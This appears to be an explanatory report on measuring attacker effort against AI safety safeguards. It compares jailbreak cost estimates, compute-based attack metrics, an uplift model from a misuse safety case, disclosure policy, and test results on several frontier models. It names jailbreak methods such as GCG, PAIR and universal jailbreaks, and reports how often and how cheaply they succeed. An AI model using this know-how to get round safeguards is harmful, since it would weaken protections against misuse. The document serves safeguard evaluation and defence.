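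FAR.AI's assumptions about how the attacker works matter even more. The longer test could take from 21 to 441 attempts, depending on how small a difference in reliability the attacker wants to detect, and the cost rises roughly in proportion. Oddly, raising the required success rate from 60% to 90% lowers the estimated cost, mainly because the attacker then needs fewer tests to confirm that a jailbreak qualifies. The four models kept the same order under all the settings FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

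The test's largest omission is adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's software fixed each combination in advance and never revised it in response to a refusal. FAR.AI left adaptive methods for a later edition because they cost more to run, though it says they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

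None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AISI's experts, with help from OpenAI, had often needed only hours to jailbreak its pre-launch versions. So "over $14,200" can't be a lower bound on every attacker's spending, because a few hours of an expert's time costs far less.

The estimate omits the costs of building the tools and replacing banned accounts, which would make attacks more expensive. So FAR.AI says that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price.

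Two comparisons that cover later models report success rates but not costs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts to get one harmful answer from Astra and 18 to get one from Neon. FAR.AI's figures, by contrast, are for a jailbreak that works on most requests in an area.

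Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models still answer harmless requests. FAR.AI's formula doesn't measure this, so a model that refused everything would get the best possible score.

### Counting operations instead of dollars

Researchers usually report the attack success rate after a fixed number of tries, which ignores differences in how much money and computing each try takes. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attacks on several measures, and its results often contradicted conclusions based on the success rate alone.

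*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it requires, as cryptographers do with the work factor. A model with *N* parameters (the numbers it learned in training) performs about 2*N* operations for each token, or piece of a word, it processes. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 trillion operations, or 2 TFLOPs, to process 250 tokens. The total for an attack includes the operations of the target model, any second model the attacker uses, and the model that judges whether the answer was harmful.

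This total, unlike a dollar figure, stays the same when a company changes its prices or an attacker finds a cheaper chip. But calculating it requires knowing how many parameters the model has, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, so the method suits open-weight models best.

The main measure is the compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on at least half the requests. The researchers allow the attack one try per request, then two, and so on up to ten, and stop working on a request once the attack succeeds on it.

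Suppose each try takes 10 TFLOPs and an attack is tried on 100 requests. It succeeds on 30 at the first try and on 25 of the remaining 70 at the second. After one try, the risk is 30% and the average compute per request is 10 TFLOPs. After two, the risk is 55% and the average is (100 × 10 + 70 × 10)/100, or 17 TFLOPs, so the compute to 50% risk is 17 TFLOPs. The attack has by then used 1,700 TFLOPs for 55 successes, or about 31 TFLOPs per success. The larger figure is comparable to Schechter's cost to break, which attributes failed attempts to the successful ones.

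### When safety training helps the attacker

Ehghaghi and colleagues used the measure to compare Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a version that had received extra safety training. They ran three published attacks. GCG needs a copy of the model's weights, PAIR uses a second AI model and adapts to the target's answers, and JailBroken doesn't adapt.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, original | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained | Success after ten tries, original | Success after ten tries, safety-trained |
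|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | never reached | 189 TFLOPs | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 31 TFLOPs | 45 TFLOPs | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 21 TFLOPs | 25 TFLOPs | 86% | 83% |

The training made the model 43% more expensive to break with PAIR but made it vulnerable to GCG. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would conclude either that the training had worked or that it had backfired, depending on the attack. The researchers attribute the difference to training on attacks written in ordinary language, which GCG's are not.

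"Never reached" is another censored result, although Ehghaghi and colleagues record it as infinity. They stopped GCG after ten tries, when it had succeeded on 36% of requests, and it might have passed 50% with more tries.

The work factor can resolve the contradiction because it depends only on the best known attack. JailBroken needed the least computing to reach 50% on both versions, and safety training raised the amount it needed from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, or by 16%. GCG took nearly eight times as much computing as JailBroken on the safety-trained model, so an attacker who had all three attacks would have had little reason to choose it. The 16% increase applies only to these three attacks, and a fourth that needed less computing could reverse the result.

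The attacks sometimes agree, as they did when the researchers tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After the first stage of post-training, neither GCG nor PAIR reached a 50% success rate within ten tries. After two further stages, GCG reached it at 504 TFLOPs and PAIR at 72, and the compute JailBroken needed had fallen by half, from 52 TFLOPs to 26. The later training made the model easier to break with all three attacks, which is much better evidence of weaker security than a result from any one of them would be.

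Averages over many requests can also hide weak areas. The JailBroken attack needed about five times as much computing to reach 50% risk on the safety-trained Qwen model for harassment as for cybercrime.

### The size of the model and the size of the bill

The computing needed to jailbreak a model depends on the model's size as well as its safeguards. Breaking the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters took GCG 20 TFLOPs, while breaking the one with 7 billion took 400. But each query to the larger model takes 14 times as much computing regardless of its safeguards, so size alone could account for most of that twentyfold increase. GCG's success rate after ten tries also fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was somewhat harder to break. JailBroken's success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

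These attacks cost very little money. A chip that performed 100 TFLOPs a second would finish 189 TFLOPs in under two seconds, which costs about a tenth of a cent at $2 an hour. Real attacks run much less efficiently. The researchers' GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or one to three minutes and 3 to 10 cents per request. Even at those prices, making an attack on a small open model 43% more expensive would not deter attackers.

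The published totals are also hard to reconcile with the method. The judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens per answer. By the researchers' formula, that takes about 32 TFLOPs per answer, more than the 21 TFLOPs they report for the whole JailBroken attack on Qwen3-4B. This discrepancy should affect comparisons between two models of the same size under the same attack less than it affects the totals.

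Differences in attack software can affect measured success rates as much as differences between models. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox for running jailbreak tests and describes errors in earlier implementations of the same attacks. Fixing these errors raised the measured success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same models and requests.

### Penalising repeated calls

An attacker may worry less about computing than about getting caught. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that each call to the target gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. In October they proposed a success rate that gives less credit to attacks that need many calls. A failure scores 0, and a success scores:

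1 − 0.2 × (*k*/*n*)²

Here *k* is the number of calls after the first and *n* is the maximum allowed. An immediate success scores 1, a success halfway through the allowance scores 0.95, and one that uses the whole allowance scores 0.8. The cost-discounted success rate is the average score over all requests.

Menon and Cheng tested three small open models with GCG, PAIR and PAP, an attack that makes only one call and so keeps its full score. For PAIR and PAP, they found:

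| Model | PAIR, plain | PAIR, discounted | PAP, plain and discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 17% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral | 31% | 24.8% | 25% |
| Zephyr | 60% | 48% | 60.8% |

PAIR has a higher success rate than PAP on Vicuna and Mistral before the discount, but a lower one on both after it. The reversal on Mistral depends on setting the maximum penalty at 0.2. At 0.19, PAIR would still lead by 25.1% to 25%. Menon and Cheng don't base the penalty on data about how often operators detect attacks, and they leave that question for later work.

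PAIR's discounted scores are all exactly 80% of its plain scores, so every success received the maximum penalty. Menon and Cheng say that PAIR used all 20 allowed rounds in their experiments. Some attacks may have succeeded earlier, but the scores don't account for this. The discount therefore reflects how Menon and Cheng ran PAIR and may greatly overstate how many calls it needed.

The allowance also differed between attacks, at 20 rounds for PAIR and 250 for GCG, and the penalty depends on the share used. An attack that uses up an allowance of 20 loses a fifth of its score, while a GCG success after 20 extra calls would lose about a tenth of one percent. Yet an operator watching for suspicious activity would have had about as many chances to notice one as the other. A fixed penalty per call would fit the purpose better. The penalty makes least sense for GCG when the attacker runs it on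 a private copy of the model, because no operator is watching.

### Finding an attack and using it

None of these three measures shows what an attacker pays over a whole campaign. AdversariaLLM records the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of using it, because some methods need a long search and others need many repeated attempts. The $48 in the worked example covers only the search and, like the cost of developing a phone exploit, is spread over every use. If the jailbreak works on 75% of requests at $0.05 per attempt, ten harmful answers cost about $4.85 each and a thousand cost about 12 cents each. Ehghaghi and colleagues' attacks mostly start afresh with each request, so their cost per answer doesn't fall with volume.

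Even for a single answer, the best attack depends on what the attacker is short of. Suppose one attack sends 40 prompts to a company's model at 5 cents each, and each prompt takes 10 TFLOPs. A second attack spends 4,000 TFLOPs searching on a small model that the attacker runs, then sends two prompts to the company's model. The search takes ten minutes on a GPU rented at $2 an hour. The first attack costs $2 and the second about 43 cents. The second uses ten times as much computing, but gives the company only two chances to notice it instead of 40. An attacker with little money or a fear of being banned would choose the second, and one with a free account and no technical skill would choose the first. A safeguard that made each prompt to the company's model half as likely to work would double the cost of the first attack to $4, but would add only 10 cents to the second if the attacker could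 make up for it by sending twice as many prompts.

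## Turning attacker effort into an estimate of risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm its safeguards will prevent. The dollars and expert hours needed to break the safeguards aren't enough to work that out. Seven hours of work might deter someone acting on a whim, but it would hardly deter someone with a year to spare. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats the difficulty of translating attacker effort into harm prevented as a key obstacle to basing release decisions on safeguard tests.

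*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way around this problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause mass harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

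### From red-team hours to expected harm

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attacker's project. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil them, in any order and wording they like. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model, and records how long each person took. The developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

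The developer tests account bans separately, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The next stage is an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI adds. Its inputs are:

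- *a*, the number of attempts a year, and *D*, the expected damage from a successful one
- how long attackers will keep trying before they give up
- the chance of success after a given time, both without the AI and with an unprotected version of it
- *Q*, the number of useful requests an attacker makes per week
- *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, which comes from the red team

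Everything except *E*(*r*) comes from expert judgement or tests of the model's dangerous abilities. The expected harm is *a* × *D* × the average chance of success, and the uplift is the harm with the protected model minus the harm without it. (The published formula for the harm without the AI contains the success curve for the unprotected model. This must be a misprint, since it would make the uplift zero or negative for every safeguarded model.)

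The safeguards enter through one equation:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who needs 80 requests and makes ten a week would take eight weeks with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another four weeks, the attacker's chance of success after 12 weeks is the same as it would have been after eight without them. Safeguards prevent harm in this risk model only because some attackers give up during the extra weeks.

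### Doubling the effort

Suppose 1,000 people a year start a harmful project that takes 24 weeks without AI and eight weeks with an unprotected model. Of these, 900 are casual attackers who would give up after four weeks on average, and 100 are determined attackers who would last a year on average. If patience in each group follows an exponential distribution, the share still working after *t* weeks is e^(−*t*/4) for the casual group and e^(−*t*/52) for the determined one.

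| | Weeks needed | Casual attackers who finish | Determined attackers who finish | Finishers the AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 2 | 63 | – |
| Unprotected model | 8 | 122 | 86 | 142 |
| Safeguards that add 4 weeks | 12 | 45 | 79 | 59 |
| Safeguards that add 8 weeks | 16 | 16 | 74 | 25 |

Doubling the added effort from four weeks to eight stops almost two-thirds of the remaining casual attackers but only 7% of the determined ones. The harm the AI adds falls by 58% if everyone who finishes is equally likely to cause harm, or by 36% if only determined attackers succeed. Safeguards that added 16 weeks would remove the uplift completely, because attackers could finish just as quickly without the AI.

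These weeks are much longer than the times AISI has reported. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to seven hours between two of the models it tested. In this example, with a 40-hour week, that rise would reduce the number of finishers the AI adds by only about 4%, because the jailbreak only has to be found once and seven hours is small compared with eight weeks of other work.

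How often the attacker has to start again matters more. If the developer blocked each jailbreak within a week, the attacker would need eight of them, which would take 56 hours, and the AI would add 27% fewer finishers than it would unprotected. A novice who took ten times as long as an expert would lose 14 weeks, and the AI would add only about four finishers. But if someone published a new jailbreak every week, the AI would again add about 142. AISI's hours alone therefore don't show whether a safeguard stops nearly all the added harm or almost none.

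### Assumptions that matter

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. Three of the assumptions are fairly harmless simplifications: that success takes at least two weeks, that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day.

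The model's other assumptions are more doubtful. It assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, but a widely publicised jailbreak could tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. It treats attempts as independent, although attackers share methods. It also assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which ignores the fear of arrest. That fear probably deters some novices, so the model is likely to overstate the risk in this respect.

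The estimate also depends on the red team trying hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and make sure they own no shares in the developer. They would let the contractors buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a novice might. The developer would also buy jailbreaks there whenever the price fell to what a novice might pay, competing with criminals much as Apple competes with exploit brokers.

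The safety case covers only novices. It separately claims that the AI can't add much risk in any other way, and experts have to defend that claim. A developer can't use the red team's hours to argue that its model is safe from a government laboratory or a professional hacking group.

### One month to respond

Safeguards can fail suddenly after release, so Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that makes them useless overnight. The risk takes time to rise because attackers still have to finish their projects. With the example settings, it passes the acceptable level after three months. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin.

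The simulation assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unprotected one. This assumption may have been pessimistic in the past, since two jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, but newer evidence supports it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, with the blocking systems switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the company's best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

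A month is far too long for some kinds of harm. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. A hacker with a working jailbreak could finish before the developer read the first report. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats open, so their method suits a months-long biology project much better than hacking. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that overly cautious settings would raise false alarms.

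### What developers have taken up

Developers have adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind plans to justify releases with safety cases for misuse, as described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun exploring documents modelled on safety cases and ways to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk.

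In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". It doesn't specify how many hours, so an outsider can't check whether the company has met that aim. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* makes the related criticism that, for earlier releases, OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but not a full valid safety case.

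FAR.AI deliberately chose a minimum standard over a full safety case, which its *AI Security Leaderboard* argues would require deep risk modelling. The standard requires only that a model resist common attacks that other companies already know how to stop. This makes it practical to test many models in two weeks, but passing the test doesn't measure how much harm is prevented.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls on researchers to measure uplift directly, by testing how much more harm people could do with a frontier model than with conventional tools. Such studies would provide measurements for the uplift model's weakest inputs, the two success curves, which now depend largely on expert opinion. They would not show how long attackers are willing to keep trying, the other uncertain input, because the volunteers are not planning an attack.

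### What carries over from software

The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far software's rules for reporting flaws suit AI. Professional Security reports that the two bodies started from the Centre's toolkit for software makers and drew up principles for schemes that pay for reports of jailbreaks and schemes that accept them without payment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should define clearly what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses before opening the scheme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two bodies also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work.

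This advice would also improve the measurements. A bounty with a clear definition of success and reproducible reports provides most of what Clymer and colleagues need for a red team that continues its work after release.

After Apple fixes an iPhone flaw, criminals can still attack anyone who hasn't installed the update, whereas the developer of a hosted model adds a safeguard for every customer at once by changing its own servers. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it had added a classifier that, according to F5 Labs, blocked the technique behind the suspension in more than 99% of tests. The classifier also flagged some legitimate coding requests.

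Attackers of a hosted model also have to test their attacks where its operator can see them. Someone developing an iPhone exploit can buy a phone and test it privately for months, but every failed attempt on ChatGPT goes to OpenAI. OpenAI says suspicious accounts may face closer monitoring, tighter blocking or a ban. Businesses that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

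Developers of models with downloadable weights have neither advantage, because they can't recall the copies or see how people use them. Even for hosted models, a repair may be incomplete. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, note that flaws in machine learning are often harder to pin down than software bugs, yet can be easy to exploit.

Developers also need to hear about a jailbreak before they can fix it quickly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI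 about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work, which a disclosure programme doesn't suit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and the confidentiality agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic leave it unclear whether the finder is allowed to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer at once, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software since 1988. The jailbreak would then have to stay secret until the slowest developer had fixed the problem, which would never happen if it works on downloadable models.

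### The cheapest model that is good enough

If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race to find a weak model before the attacker gives up or attracts attention. An estimate of risk should therefore use the lowest cost of getting help from any model capable of the task.

FAR.AI priced jailbreaks of four models for hacking, and Grok 4.5 was the cheapest at $206. If all four models could do what the attacker wanted, that was the relevant cost, and doubling the cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 would have prevented no harm. If only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could do it, only the safeguards on those two models mattered.

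Stronger safeguards on leading models are therefore most useful for tasks that weaker models can't yet do. Weaker models may soon catch up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best closed models on hacking, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). F5 Labs (2026) found that flagship models were becoming more similar in capability but not in security. In July its security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3.

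Switching also complicates the uplift calculation, because the harm "without the AI" depends on which other AIs are available. Suppose two companies each sell an equally capable, unprotected model. If either withdrew its model, attackers would use the other and still need eight weeks, so each company could truthfully report an uplift of zero, even though the two models together add 142 finishers a year. Vaccaro and colleagues avoid this by comparing each model with conventional tools. A regulator responsible for the total harm needs that comparison, although a company deciding on its own release has reason to prefer comparing its model with the other AIs available.

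### Do the AI measures agree on GPT-5.5?

AISI's experts and FAR.AI's toolkit both attacked GPT-5.5, and both tests included requests for help with hacking.

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| When | before the April 2026 launch | week of 29 June 2026 |
| Attacker | experts developing an attack | software and one expert combining ready-made techniques |
| Goal | forbidden help on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks | harmful answers to at least 75% of 72 requests in a chat |
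| Result | success after six hours | no success with 1,500 combinations |

Taken separately, the first result suggests that a skilled attacker could break the model in a working day, and the second suggests that the model withstands every attack in common use. Both could be true, because OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI's attack, so FAR.AI tested a later and possibly stronger version. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

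The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were much closer together, which helps to separate these explanations. AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks for hacking before the launch on 9 July and expected more, yet FAR.AI found none in the week of 13 July. The disagreement is therefore probably due more to the kind of attack than to changes in the safeguards.

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol also did much worse than AISI's experts. The company used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, which would cost more than $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Using the best universal jailbreak from the search, the model solved 10% of the hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. A few skilled people with inside information about the safeguards can evidently find better jailbreaks than a very large automated search.

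Rankings of which areas and models are better defended seem to hold across methods, but the absolute cost of an attack does not. Davies's team found biology much harder to jailbreak than other areas on the model it compared, and FAR.AI found the same with its toolkit on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. F5 Labs and FAR.AI also both ranked a Grok model last.

### What a comparable report must state

Most of the disagreement over GPT-5.5 comes from differences in how the testers worked. Two reports on attacker effort are comparable only if each of them states:

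- *Attacker skill*: how many people took part, what experience they had, and whether they had attacked the developer's earlier models
- *Access*: whether they used ordinary accounts or had inside information, and whether the developer was banning accounts
- *Goal*: the harm area, the number of requests, the share that had to succeed, and how accurate the answers had to be
- *Budget*: the hours, money and computing available, including time spent building tools
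- *Stopping rule*: whether the search ended at the first success, at a fixed limit, or when the testers lost interest
- *Date*: when the test took place, and which versions of the model and its safeguards it covered
- *Failures*: every search that found nothing, with the effort spent on it, reported as a lower bound
- *Finding and reusing*: what the first jailbreak cost, what each later use cost, and how long the jailbreak kept working

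The last item matters most for estimating risk, and the published figures for GPT-5.5 don't cover it. If AISI's six hours of work produced a jailbreak that OpenAI would have blocked after one day, a hacker with a month of work to do would have needed a new one every day. If the jailbreak would have lasted the whole month and spread to a thousand people, the effort would have come to about 22 seconds of an expert's time per person.
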